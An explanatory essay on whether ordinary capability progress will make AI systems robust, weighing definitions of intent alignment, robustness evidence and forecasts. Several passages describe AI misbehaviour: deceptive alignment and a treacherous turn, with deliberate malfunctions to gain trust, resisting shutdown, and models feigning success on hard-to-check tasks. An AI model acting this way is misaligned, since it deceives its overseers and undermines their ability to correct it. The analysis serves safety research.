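# The argument that ordinary capability progress will make AI systems robust

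## Motivation, competence and capability robustness

Robustness, in machine learning, is a system's ability to keep working when its inputs differ from those in training, when it faces a task nobody foresaw, or when someone tries to make it fail. Engineers care about it because a model that scores well in the laboratory can still fail in use. AI safety researchers also care because an advanced AI system could do harm either by pursuing something its operators do not want or by making mistakes while pursuing exactly what they want. Some of these researchers hold that such mistakes will diminish anyway as developers make AI more useful, and that safety research should therefore concentrate on what the systems are trying to do.

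That position relies on a distinction between motivation, which is what a system is trying to bring about, and competence, which is the knowledge and ability it has to do so. Most of the vocabulary comes from three short online posts that safety researchers wrote between 2018 and 2020. The definitions are looser than one might expect given how much argument now depends on them.

### Trying to do what the operator wants

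Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, called an AI system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who is working as hard as possible on H's behalf. He notes that this assistant could still misunderstand an instruction or be wrong about what H wants at that moment. They might know too little about the world to notice that an action has a harmful side effect, or notice the side effect but not realise that H would mind. They might even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. More knowledge would make them a better assistant but not a more aligned one in Christiano's sense, because they were already trying to do what H wants.

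Suppose the assistant buys apples because they think H likes them, when in fact H prefers oranges. Christiano counts this as aligned behaviour because he means the definition *de dicto*, so the assistant only has to aim at "what H wants", under that description. Read *de re*, the definition would require the assistant to aim at the particular thing H wants, namely oranges, and the apple-buyer would be misaligned. That reading would make every gap in an AI's knowledge of people an alignment problem, whereas the *de dicto* reading makes it a problem of competence. An aligned assistant can also misjudge whether to check with H before going to the shop, which means weighing how much the choice matters, how sure they already are and how annoying the question would be.

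Christiano preferred the narrow definition partly because he thought the problems it leaves out were less urgent and would need different techniques. In the discussion under the post, he retracted that statement because a definition is a bad place to settle research priorities, though he still thought the problems were different enough to treat separately. Other researchers use "alignment" for all the work of making advanced AI turn out well, so the narrow property needed its own name. Christiano called it "intent alignment" when he explained it to Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021). His example of a stereotypical failure was an AI that wants a great many paperclips in the long run while humanity wants to flourish.

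Christiano acknowledged that the definition is rough. It is not clear what "trying" means for a machine, and one cannot simply infer a system's motives from the objective its designers optimised it for. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but people generally do not try to maximise their number of descendants. He thought "what H wants" was even harder to define. The definition also requires some competence to make sense: if an assistant is too weak to recognise H or communicate with H, there may be no point in asking whether it is aligned with H.

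### From good intentions to good outcomes

Operators ultimately care about what a system does. Evan Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology*, connected motives to results with a set of definitions, three of which matter here. A system is *impact aligned* if it does not take actions that people would judge bad, dangerous or catastrophic. It is *capability robust* if it performs well on its "behavioral objective" even in conditions unlike its training. And it is *intent aligned* if the optimal policy for that behavioral objective would be impact aligned, a policy being a rule for choosing what to do in each situation. Hubinger then asserts an implication:

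intent alignment + capability robustness → impact alignment

A system's behavioral objective is the goal it appears to pursue, judging by its behaviour. Hubinger formally defines it as the goal that a perfect form of inverse reinforcement learning would recover from unlimited data. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of techniques for inferring the goal that would explain a system's behaviour. The shopping trip shows why this requires a lot of data. One purchase of apples fits the goals "buy apples" and "bring H whatever H likes" equally well. If H then mentions oranges and the assistant comes home with oranges, only the second goal still fits.

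The "optimal policy" is what the system would do if it pursued the same goal and never made mistakes. Intent alignment is a claim about this error-free version of the system, and capability robustness is the claim that the real system stays close enough to it when conditions change.

Intent alignment and capability robustness are both necessary. Without capability robustness, the well-meaning assistant might manage H's medicines without knowing that two of them interact. To show why intent alignment is also needed, a reader of Hubinger's post suggested a robot whose only goal is to beat its owner at chess. While the robot is weak, it concentrates on finding good moves and hurts nobody. A much stronger robot with the same goal works out that it can also win by drugging the owner's tea, so added competence makes things worse. Hubinger defines intent alignment in terms of the optimal policy,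 so the chess robot fails the test from the beginning, when it is still too weak to do anything but play chess.

The weak robot also shows that impact alignment does not imply intent alignment. It is not intent aligned, but it is impact aligned for now because it does nothing that people would object to. A clean record is therefore poor evidence of good motives in a system that has not yet had the ability or opportunity to misbehave.

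*Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, a 2021 response, points out that Hubinger's implication depends on inferring a system's objective from its behaviour. Some trained systems may search internally for actions that serve a goal, and intent could be defined by that internal goal instead. Capability robustness would then no longer be exactly what intent alignment lacks. The post provisionally calls the replacement "inner robustness", which concerns how the system achieves its internal goal. Christiano's word "trying" is arguably closer to this internal definition than to Hubinger's behavioural one. The two definitions of intent alignment differ, though they agree on the apple-buyer and the chess robot.

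### Two axes instead of one

The usual way to measure robustness is with a single number, the drop in a system's score on its intended task when it leaves its training conditions. Vlad Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, argued that the single number hides something. The note came out of work with Joar Skalse, Chris van Merwijk and Hubinger on trained systems that themselves search for ways to reach a goal. Put such a system somewhere new and it may simply break, achieving nothing in particular. Or it may carry on skilfully towards a goal that coincided with the intended one during training and no longer does. Either way the score is poor. Mikulik therefore proposed two axes, roughly "capabilities" and "alignment", which give four corners:

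| | Skill carries over to new conditions | Skill breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Intended goal carries over | The system does the job | Well-meaning mistakes |
| Goal comes apart from the intended one | Competent pursuit of the wrong thing | Confusion |

On this view, more robustness is not always good. If a system's goal differs from its operators' goal, they may well prefer it to be confused rather than competent. If its skills extend to situations where people are trying to shut it down, it might hinder them. Mikulik matches the two kinds of failure to what Christiano had elsewhere called benign and malign failures.

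In 2019 the worry that an AI system might competently pursue a wrong goal was largely theoretical. In 2021 Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey reported the first explicit demonstrations in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. In new conditions the agents kept their abilities but used them to pursue the wrong objective. These demonstrations show that such failures can occur in trained agents, but not how common they are.

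There are also clear examples of the opposite failure. A commenter on *2-D Robustness* pointed to robots that plan their movements by search. Engineers write the goal by hand, so it is fairly clear what the robot is supposed to optimise. In unfamiliar settings, these robots often do badly at that goal because finding a good plan is too hard for the search algorithm.

Mikulik admitted that neither axis has an obvious measure. Another commenter, William_S, suggested measuring capabilities by inferring a reward function from what the system does in the new conditions, then counting the training steps a fresh system needs to earn as much of that reward as the original did. More steps would mean the original was more competent. This method depends on inferring the right reward function, and behaviour alone does not determine which one is right, because a clumsy pursuit of one goal can look just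 like a skilful pursuit of another. Researchers therefore dispute whether motive and competence can be cleanly separated in trained networks at all. Defenders of the distinction reply that people distinguish incompetence from bad intent all the time.

### What "performs well" leaves open

A reviewer of Hubinger's post on the AI Alignment Forum raised a different objection to capability robustness. Hubinger requires a system to perform "well" outside its training conditions, and the reviewer could not tell what counts as well, or under what assumptions. The difficulty comes from the no-free-lunch theorems, which state that no learning method beats any other across all possible problems.

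No system can do well under every possible shift from its training distribution. Suppose a system faces ten yes-or-no questions unlike any in its training, and we assume nothing about how the new answers relate to the old ones. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible answer keys, and whatever the system answers, its average score over all of them is five out of ten, the same as for a coin flip. It can do better only if the world rules out most of the keys. The phrase "performs well off-distribution" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies which shifts count. The reviewer guessed that Hubinger might have in mind either of two quite different abilities, continuing to learn after release or detecting unfamiliar conditions and failing gracefully, or some mixture of them.

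The theorems show that the definition is incomplete, but they do not make robustness impossible in practice, because the actual world is far more orderly than a random answer key. The reviewer gave another example that seems more damaging, a well-meaning AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous AI. This researcher may be extremely able by ordinary standards. If "well" means ordinary high competence, the researcher has both good intentions and capability robustness, yet the outcome is a catastrophe, so Hubinger's implication is false. The implication holds if "well" means that the agent never makes a mistake people would judge catastrophic, but then it is true almost by definition, and capability robustness becomes a very demanding property.

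Evidence that average error is falling supports the expectation that ordinary progress will make AI systems capability robust, but only on the modest reading of the term, and the implication depends on the demanding reading.

### The properties that the term bundles together

Much of the vagueness goes away once one stops treating capability robustness as a single property. At least five things travel under the name:

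- Low average error in new conditions. The average here runs over the tasks a system meets in use, which may differ from those in its training. Researchers call that difference distribution shift.
- Consistency, the degree to which a system gives the same result when it attempts the same task again.
- Rarity of catastrophic failure. What counts here is the probability of a loss beyond some disastrous threshold, and it can be so small that ordinary tests never turn up a case.
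- Adversarial robustness, the ability to keep performing well when someone searches for inputs that cause failure. An opponent picks the input, so the average over typical inputs is beside the point.
- Knowledge of its own limits. Part of this is calibration: of the answers a system gives with 90% confidence, about nine in ten should be right. The rest is acting on that knowledge, by asking for help or stopping.

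Two systems with the same average error rate can differ in consistency and in how well they withstand an opponent. Suppose two systems each attempt the same hundred tasks repeatedly and fail on 1% of attempts. System A fails at random, with a 1% chance on every task. System B always fails on one task and always succeeds on the other ninety-nine, so it is perfectly consistent, while A is not. If users run each task three times and take the majority result, A's error rate drops to about 0.03%, provided its failures are independent, while B's stays at 1%. An opponent who discovers B's weak task can make B fail every time, but can make A fail only about once per hundred tries because A has no weaker task to find.

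The 1% figure also doesn't measure how much harm a failure does. The task B does badly might be spelling an unusual surname or closing a valve in a chemical plant. If B reliably reports that it cannot close the valve, the operator can send a person instead, and B's error rate on that task hardly matters.

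## The argument, its premises and its proponents

The case for concentrating on motivation is largely a forecast about competence. Its proponents have made parts of it in forum comments, interviews and one long research paper, and none of them sets out the whole argument in one place. Put together, it has four premises:

1. Failures of competence become rarer as AI systems improve.
2. The failures of competence that remain are mostly small.
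3. Ordinary development brings this about, because everyone who wants useful AI wants it to be competent.
4. Greater capability does not repair a system's motivation, and it makes a badly motivated system more dangerous.

Therefore safety researchers do most good by working on motivation.

### What the conclusion needs

The conclusion compares two uses of the same people's time. Let *C* be the harm that failures of competence would do if safety researchers ignored them, and let *c* be the fraction of that harm their work could prevent. Let *M* and *m* be the same quantities for failures of motivation. Work on motivation then does more good if

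*m* × *M* > *c* × *C*

Premises 1 to 3 are reasons to think that *C* is small, and premise 4 is a reason to think that *M* is large, but no premise concerns *m* or *c*. The argument therefore also depends on an unstated assumption that research on motivation can make progress. Suppose *M* is 100 and *C* is 10, but motivation is such a hard problem that research would prevent only 0.5% of *M*, compared with 20% of *C*. Work on motivation would then prevent 0.5 units of harm, and work on competence would prevent 2.

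The conclusion requires premise 4. If greater capability also improved motives, *M* would shrink along with *C*, and the argument would give no reason to prefer one kind of work to the other. Only the first half of the premise is strictly necessary, but the second half explains why proponents expect the problem of motivation to get worse while other problems get better.

Premise 3 is almost as important. If error rates are falling because safety researchers work on them, the fall is no reason for those researchers to stop. The argument would work without premise 3 only if premise 2 held so strongly that the remaining failures were trivial, however many there were.

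Premises 1 and 2 can partly substitute for each other, because total harm depends on both how often failures happen and how bad they are. But premise 1 is about the failure rate, and the number of occasions on which a failure could do harm may be growing as that rate falls. If the rate falls tenfold while people use the systems a hundred times as much, there are ten times as many failures. A falling rate is therefore not enough without premise 2, and proponents rely mostly on premise 2.

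### Shah's comment and Christiano's qualification

The idea of dividing research into a motivation problem and a competence problem comes from a comment that Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, left under Christiano's 2018 post. Shah compared this division with another plan, in which researchers first define the behaviour they want from an AI system and then work out how to obtain it. He worried that a slight error in the definition could lead to very bad outcomes, because a system that optimises hard for a flawed target tends to exploit the flaw. A system that tries to help could also make mistakes, but Shah thought these much less likely to cause something like human extinction, writing that "incompetence probably leads to small problems, not big ones".

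That is premise 2, offered as a judgement without data. Shah allowed one exception, that a well-meaning AI might build an unaligned successor. He also gave a reason to expect progress on motivation. He could easily imagine a person who genuinely tries to help him, but not one who knows how to work out the best possible behaviour for his goals, so at least one kind of mind already solves the motivation problem. He listed several drawbacks of his division, including that it is informal and that few people had worked on it.

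Wei Dai, another AI safety researcher, replied that some urgent problems fall on the competence side. Shah agreed that he was less optimistic about one of them, protecting people's values from manipulation.

Christiano withdrew his remark that the subproblems outside his definition of alignment were "much less urgent". He did not think it obvious that alignment should take priority over those problems or over other aspects of safety. He regarded their relative priority as a quantitative and empirical question, on which people who share his definition can disagree.

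### Mistakes in Google DeepMind's safety plan

Seven years later, a Google DeepMind research plan divided the work in a similar way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes how the company hopes to prevent incidents severe enough to significantly harm humanity. It distinguishes four areas of risk: misuse by a malicious user, misalignment, mistakes, and structural risks that arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems. The plan covers the first two and leaves mistakes and structural risks out of scope.

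In this plan, a mistake is harm that an AI system causes without knowing that its outputs would cause it. The main example is an AI agent that runs a power grid. The agent doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line, burns it out and causes a power cut.

The definition depends heavily on the word "know", which Shah and colleagues use very broadly. A system counts as knowing if the reason for a harmful output lies in the system or its training process, so that one could in principle predict the output from there, even if the system could not put the reason into words. A model that turns down loan applicants from a minority because of a bias it learned in training is therefore misaligned. But an AI that jokes about death to a user at a funeral has made a mistake if nobody told it about the funeral. Much of what people would ordinarily call incompetence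 may count as misalignment under this definition, which makes the category DeepMind sets aside narrower than the one in premises 1 to 3.

Shah and colleagues set AI mistakes aside mainly because of safety engineering, which is a different reason from the one in premise 3. They argue that where there is no adversary, standard practices such as testing can reduce risk drastically, and should work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones. These practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, though they concede that this is partly because "severe" is a high bar. Where there are adversaries, people build defences against deliberate attack, and those defences should also stop accidents.

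The plan lists four mitigations for mistakes, and the first is better AI capabilities. The second is to keep AI out of situations with extreme stakes, such as the decision to use nuclear weapons. The third is a "shield", a separate system that checks each action before it takes effect. Engineers have used one with an AI that cools data centres. The fourth is to deploy in stages, starting where errors do little harm, as developers of self-driving cars do.

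Premise 3 is that competence failures will shrink without any special effort on safety, but three of these four mitigations are special efforts. Someone has to build the shield, run the staged trials and decide which settings are off limits. Shah and colleagues expect the usual precautions to contain mistakes, on the explicit condition that people keep applying them to AI. One could agree with them that mistakes are a lesser risk and still conclude that more people should work on preventing mistakes.

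Shah and colleagues give capability progress as a second reason in their fuller discussion. They write that mistakes come from a lack of ability or a lack of information, and that many people are already working to make AI more capable. That work helps more with ability than with information. A more capable grid agent still cannot know about a worn line if nobody recorded the wear, although it might notice a gap in the maintenance log and ask. Hospital staff often pass on key information by word of mouth, so an AI that sees only the digital records can decide badly however well it reasons. An AI system that breaks a large problem into nested parts can create similar gaps for itself, because the process working on one part may not have information about the purpose of the whole, and the process that combines the answers may not receive the reservations that came with them. Shah and colleagues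 compare this to the Challenger space shuttle disaster, in which upper management did not take concerns from lower levels seriously enough.

They expect the potential harm from mistakes to increase as AI agents do more in the world, but they find it "relatively implausible" that a mistake could cause severe harm by itself. They think this is most plausible in original research and in the military. An AI doing original research might develop a dangerous technology without realising the danger. Scientists have already warned about their example, "mirror life", but a future invention might not get such a warning. In the military, competition could push armed forces to deploy AI despite extreme stakes. Both cases are exceptions to premise 2. The military case is also a problem for premise 3, because the demand for useful AI is what would lead armed forces to deploy a system before it was ready.

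In the plan, Shah and colleagues also treat improved capability, which prevents mistakes, as contributing to the kind of misalignment that worries them most, as stated in premise 4. This is deceptive alignment, in which a system pursues a long-term goal that it knows its developers do not share and deliberately disempowers people to achieve it. In their account, it requires a combination of training that rewards the wrong behaviour, a learned goal that extends badly to new situations, and improved capability.

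### Why the world corrects beliefs but not goals

Capability makes bad motives more dangerous. When Filan asked Christiano how a misaligned AI could be so much worse than a bad employee, Christiano accepted the comparison but asked listeners to imagine ten bad employees for every human, doing virtually all the important cognitive work and running most of the militaries that matter. People might be unable to dismiss these AIs, both because nobody else could do the work as efficiently and because the AIs could stop anyone who tried. An AI that makes honest mistakes has no bad motive to resist correction.

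The harder claim is that becoming more capable does not improve a system's motives. The best-known argument for it comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose leading researchers are very pessimistic about advanced AI. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that "reality hits back" at false beliefs. A system with a false belief makes wrong predictions, and training then adjusts whatever produced them. Training does not similarly correct a goal that fits the training cases but differs from the intended goal elsewhere.

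Suppose engineers train two household robots to tidy up. One learns the goal of making the house tidy, and the other learns the goal of having its owner see a tidy house. In every training session, both put the toys in the box and earn full reward, so the rewards create no pressure to change either goal. A robot with a false belief about where the box is, by contrast, would lose reward on its next attempt.

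Two beliefs, like two goals, can agree on all the training data and diverge later, which is the no-free-lunch problem again. Goals and beliefs differ in what happens after training. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), a post from the AI company Goodfire AI, explains this difference with two imagined models. One has learned from flawed data to expect logarithms to begin with the digit 2. When it models a suspension bridge and gets the wrong results, it traces the error to the logarithm and recalculates without relying on that expectation. It doesn't need to be told to do this, because a wrong logarithm interferes with whatever it is trying to achieve.

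The other model's trainers wanted it to value niceness, but their data also rewarded flattery, and it has come to enjoy making people depend on it. If the model notices this desire, it can only evaluate it using the desires it already has. It might drop the flattery, but it might equally drop the niceness or blend the two into something new. The bridge calculation fails regardless of what the model wants, but there is no comparable test for the desire.

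The Goodfire post adds that competence is easier to train than good values. If engineers accidentally train a model on the Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather data, the model still gains knowledge. Instilling good values requires much more precision, and those values can be a handicap in training. A system with something like human empathy might waste effort questioning whether it should spend its time on ten million calculus problems, and so lose out to a system with a stranger, more single-minded goal.

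Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), compares general competence to a well that learning systems slide into from many starting points, because the same lessons about accurate thinking are useful almost everywhere. He calls what they use that competence for a "free parameter", and argues that no similar well draws it towards their operators' preferences. Shah had instead suggested in his 2018 comment that slightly wrong motives might do little damage, because a system that is roughly willing to accept correction may tend to become more so. Soares expects that at some point a system will become able to master fields far from its training, in what he calls a "sharp left turn", and that the training that made it accept being shut down will then fail.

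Yudkowsky and Soares use human evolution as their historical example. Abilities that evolved in the ancestral environment also let people land on the moon, yet people who understand what evolution selected them for still use contraception. This is good evidence that a mind can understand the aim behind its design without adopting it, but much weaker evidence about what AI developers will produce, because it is one case and natural selection had no foresight. Soares grants that human developers have a better chance than natural selection did, because they can anticipate the problem and adjust how they train AI systems.

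### What a falling accident rate shows

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom tells a story about people who see AI become safer as it becomes more capable and draw too broad a lesson. Driverless trucks crash and military drones kill civilians because of errors of judgement by the AI. Some people call for regulation and others for smarter systems. As the systems get smarter, cars have fewer accidents and military robots hit fewer bystanders, so the public concludes that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then build a far more general AI, which behaves better and better in a closed test environment as they increase its intelligence, but turns against them after they let it out.

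Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. In his story, premises 1 to 3 hold for cars and robots, but the public wrongly extends them from competence to motivation. The argument for concentrating on motivation is free of that mistake, and the story illustrates its fourth premise. An AI need not have planned the betrayal from the start. Bostrom imagines one whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. For years it does this by being helpful, until it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better.

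A good record is weaker evidence of good motives the more likely a badly motivated system is to produce the same record. If well-meaning and scheming systems each have a 95% chance of passing every test, a pass leaves the odds unchanged. If scheming systems reveal their motives half the time, a pass multiplies the odds in favour of good motives by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. So the disagreement is partly about whether bad motives would show early.

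In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Shah said that any AI that caused human extinction would almost certainly have done it by deception. He said he would be very surprised if nobody had caught AI systems deceiving people in an earlier, less serious case.

Bostrom's story also makes it harder to say what counts as a mistake. He suggests that a scheming AI might malfunction on purpose, in some interesting or reassuring way, so that engineers believe they have learned something and trust its successor more. The engineers would then record a failure of motivation as a failure of competence, and the system would have partly produced the accident statistics that are supposed to support premise 1. The story gives no reason to think such sabotage is likely, but it does show that engineers need a way to recognise mistakes before they can count them.

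### The case that motives improve too

The strongest challenge to premise 4 is that ordinary development might improve motives as well. In the interview with AI Impacts, Shah estimated a chance of about 90% that advanced AI would not cause extinction by working against humans, even with no further intervention from people who focus on the long-term future. He called this number extremely rough. His main reason was that AI would develop gradually, so developers would see safety problems in milder forms and fix them. He pointed to fairness, which researchers began to work on a great deal once someone noticed that AI systems treated groups unequally. He also expected developers to be careful because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else.

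If that is right, premise 3 applies to motivation as well as competence, because people who want useful AI also want it to do what they ask.

Shah also doubted that future systems would have separate parts for goals and intelligence. A system that learns from rewards acquires habits that tended to earn reward, and he did not think these divide cleanly into an objective and a general ability to pursue it. If so, there may be no separate objective that could stay wrong while the system's abilities improve. He was unsure whether this made AI safer, but said it made him less confident in the usual arguments for danger.

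In a 2020 comment on Hubinger's definitions, he went a little further, saying he expected performance to improve smoothly with more computing power, data and model capacity, with no clear divide between robust capabilities and robust objectives. This view is hard to reconcile with premise 4. It also fits poorly with his own 2018 division, although researchers can divide their work along lines that the finished systems do not follow. By 2025 he was the first author of a plan with misalignment as one of its two main targets, so he does not seem to have expected scale alone to solve the problem.

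Beren Millidge makes a more direct case in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He argues that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about, so an AI's understanding of what people value should generalize further to new situations than its ability to act in them. For example, the component that scores a language model's answers during training is often a small addition to a much larger model. Checking a proof is also easier in theory than finding one, and young children know whether they like what is happening to them long before they can do much about it. Millidge adds that a system unsure whether something is good can assume it is bad and usually do fine, whereas uncertainty about how to act has no such easy fix.

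This is a good case that AI systems will understand human values, and much of it has held up. It is less clear that a system that understands values will pursue them. Soares expects AI systems to get better at answering moral questions but considers this little evidence either way, for the same reason that knowing about evolution does not make people want more children. Millidge's argument is stronger if engineers can connect the part of a system that judges outcomes to the part that acts. He thinks this is trivial for a system that plans explicitly towards a goal it has been given. He expects powerful systems to act from learned habits as well, and says he does not fully understand how to instil values in such systems. He also warns that a capable system optimising directly against a weaker judge may find outcomes the judge wrongly approves.

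### What language models show so far

*Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks with measures of general ability and found that scores on alignment benchmarks largely track a model's general capabilities and the computing power used to train it. This supports Shah and Millidge only if the benchmarks measure alignment, and the paper suggests that they may mostly measure how well a model does tasks that businesses value. A well-meaning model and a merely able one would both score highly on such tasks, so the correlation doesn't show that more capable models mean well.

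Direct attempts to instil good motives have had mixed results. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers gave a model an extra stage of training on either "aligned" or "misaligned" documents. The choice of documents affected results on tests close to that training, but the difference largely disappeared on more realistic tests, where the model chatted or worked as an agent. This suggests that one method of shaping motives has only a limited effect. It is not evidence that bad motives persist, since the effect of the misaligned documents largely disappeared too.

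Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) also describes capable models that, in daily use, aim to appear successful and hardly seem to try on tasks that are very hard to check. They include Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which Anthropic had presented as very well aligned. These are one researcher's impressions, and it is hard to tell from outside whether a model lacks effort or skill. Still, these models were far more capable than any available in 2018, and the added capability had not removed the problem.

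*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of this debate, compares the two claims about generalisation and traces the disagreement partly to different assumptions about supervision. Failed predictions correct an AI's beliefs, and close human supervision can partly correct its motives in a similar way. When an AI works and learns on its own, the world still gives it plenty of correction about its beliefs but none about its goals. The review's conclusion is mostly pessimistic. If supervision matters in this way, premise 4 is weakest for systems whose work people can check and strongest for autonomous systems, which could also do the most harm.

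Supervision also affects premise 3. A false belief gets corrected only if its consequences reach the system or its developers, as they do when code fails to run or a bridge design does not hold. On the hard-to-check tasks that Redwood Research describes, a poor answer may produce no visible failure. A lack of feedback can leave a system incompetent as easily as badly motivated.

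## Average error and how it falls as systems improve

Premise 1 is that failures of competence become rarer as AI systems improve. As a claim about averages, it is better supported than any other part of the argument. It is less clear how quickly error falls to the very low levels that unsupervised work requires, and newer models have done worse than older ones on a few measures.

### Scaling laws

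A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. Formally, the loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of the computing power that goes into training:

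*L* = *a* × *C*^(−α)

Here *C* is the amount of computing power, *a* is a constant and the exponent α determines how fast the loss falls. Kaplan and colleagues estimated α at about 0.05. At that value, using ten times as much computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, an 11% cut. To cut the loss tenfold, a developer would need 10^(1/0.05) = 10²⁰ times as much computing power. If the exponent were 0.5, a hundred times as much would be enough.

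No developer will ever have 10²⁰ times as much computing power, but loss is not the same as the rate of mistakes. Some loss will always remain, because nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. Small reductions in the rest can matter a great deal. If the loss falls by 0.1 per token, a typical 50-token passage becomes about 150 (e⁵) times as probable under the model. Mistakes on a task can therefore fall much faster than the loss, and the scaling law for loss doesn't give the rate of mistakes.

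Other things besides more computing power also lower the loss. In 2026 OpenAI's figures showed a sudden improvement in how well its models predict text. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the LessWrong forum, gw (2026) attributes this to two years of accumulated research arriving at once, together with larger training runs after a period when OpenAI had failed to scale them up. This is an outsider's guess from public information. If it is right, the improvement came from work that OpenAI would have done anyway, as expected under premise 3.

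### Accuracy in new conditions

Researchers usually measure loss on text that resembles the training data, so a scaling law leaves open what happens under distribution shift. The early evidence on that came from image recognition. Taori and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared about 200 models on familiar and unfamiliar pictures. They wanted to separate models that were unusually robust from models that were simply better at everything, so they defined *effective robustness* as

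accuracy in new conditions − the accuracy there that one would predict from accuracy in familiar conditions

Suppose models that get 80% of familiar photographs right usually get 68% of the new ones right. A model that scores 80% and 74% has an effective robustness of six points, because it scores six points higher than usual on the new photographs. Another model scores 90% and 80%, as the trend across models predicts, so it has no effective robustness. It still gets only 20% of the new photographs wrong, compared with 32% for a typical model that scores 80% on familiar ones. Taori and colleagues found that most robustness techniques gave little or no effective robustness on natural changes of this kind, while training on larger and more varied data sometimes gave some.

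*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that the trend was widespread. The two accuracies were strongly correlated for everyday objects, satellite images and photographs of wildlife, across model designs, training set sizes and lengths of training. This supported premise 1, because developers who improved accuracy in the ordinary way also got fewer errors in new conditions. But the correlation was weaker in some cases, including artificially corrupted pictures and a set of tissue images. Even a strong correlation doesn't close the gap between the two accuracies.

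Ordinary progress has since done better than the trend. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on hundreds of millions of pictures and their captions from the internet. CLIP and an older kind of classifier both scored 76% on the standard ImageNet photographs, but on sketches of the same kinds of object CLIP scored 60% and the older model 25%. Fang and colleagues (2022) traced this difference mainly to the variety of CLIP's training pictures, so a developer who gathered more varied data to make a model more useful would also have made it more robust.

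Teney and colleagues (2022) found real datasets on which accuracy after a shift in conditions fell as accuracy in familiar conditions rose. A model that examines tissue samples might gain accuracy at one hospital by relying on how that hospital stains its slides, and then do worse at the next. Better average accuracy in familiar conditions usually indicates better accuracy elsewhere, but this depends on whether the patterns that raise the score still hold after the shift.

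### How long a task AI systems can complete

For AI agents, which carry out multi-step work on a computer, the best-known measure of progress is the time horizon. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, hires skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on each task several times and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and defines the 80% horizon in the same way. Human time serves as a measure of a task's difficulty, and the agent usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

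*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure and reported that the 50% horizon had been doubling every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The interval is wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

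METR has since added longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's newest evaluations of public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, because METR did not time people on them.

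The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the earlier results while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A forecast that horizons will double within a few months could therefore be right even if a model's current horizon is two days of work rather than the estimated one day.

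METR's original tasks are tidier than most jobs because they come with clear instructions and a computer can check the result. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave figures on how agents perform in the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks to do with running models. On this evidence, the 50% horizon for real research at OpenAI is around three hours, far short of a working week.

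The gap is larger at higher reliability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Faisal gives Naam's internal figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google, so the extrapolated horizons would be roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

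This comparison puts METR's chart at a disadvantage in two ways. Naam sets the internal data against values inferred from a general index of AI ability rather than measured directly by METR. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could do. If more than a fifth of the requests at every length are impossible or hopelessly unclear, no agent can have an 80% horizon. However, a factor of 30 or 40 is too large to attribute to the choice of index without further evidence. Premise 1 holds because performance in real use is also improving, but probably more slowly than METR's doubling time suggests.

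A growing horizon also doesn't guarantee that fewer tasks fail, because people give longer tasks to more capable agents. Someone who always assigns work at the agent's 80% horizon will see one task in five fail however much the agent improves, though the failed tasks will be longer.

### What each further nine costs

An 80% success rate is too low for a lot of work. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a handful of broken tasks could distort the result. It expects the trend at higher reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, but a similar growth rate wouldn't show how far the 99% horizon is behind the others.

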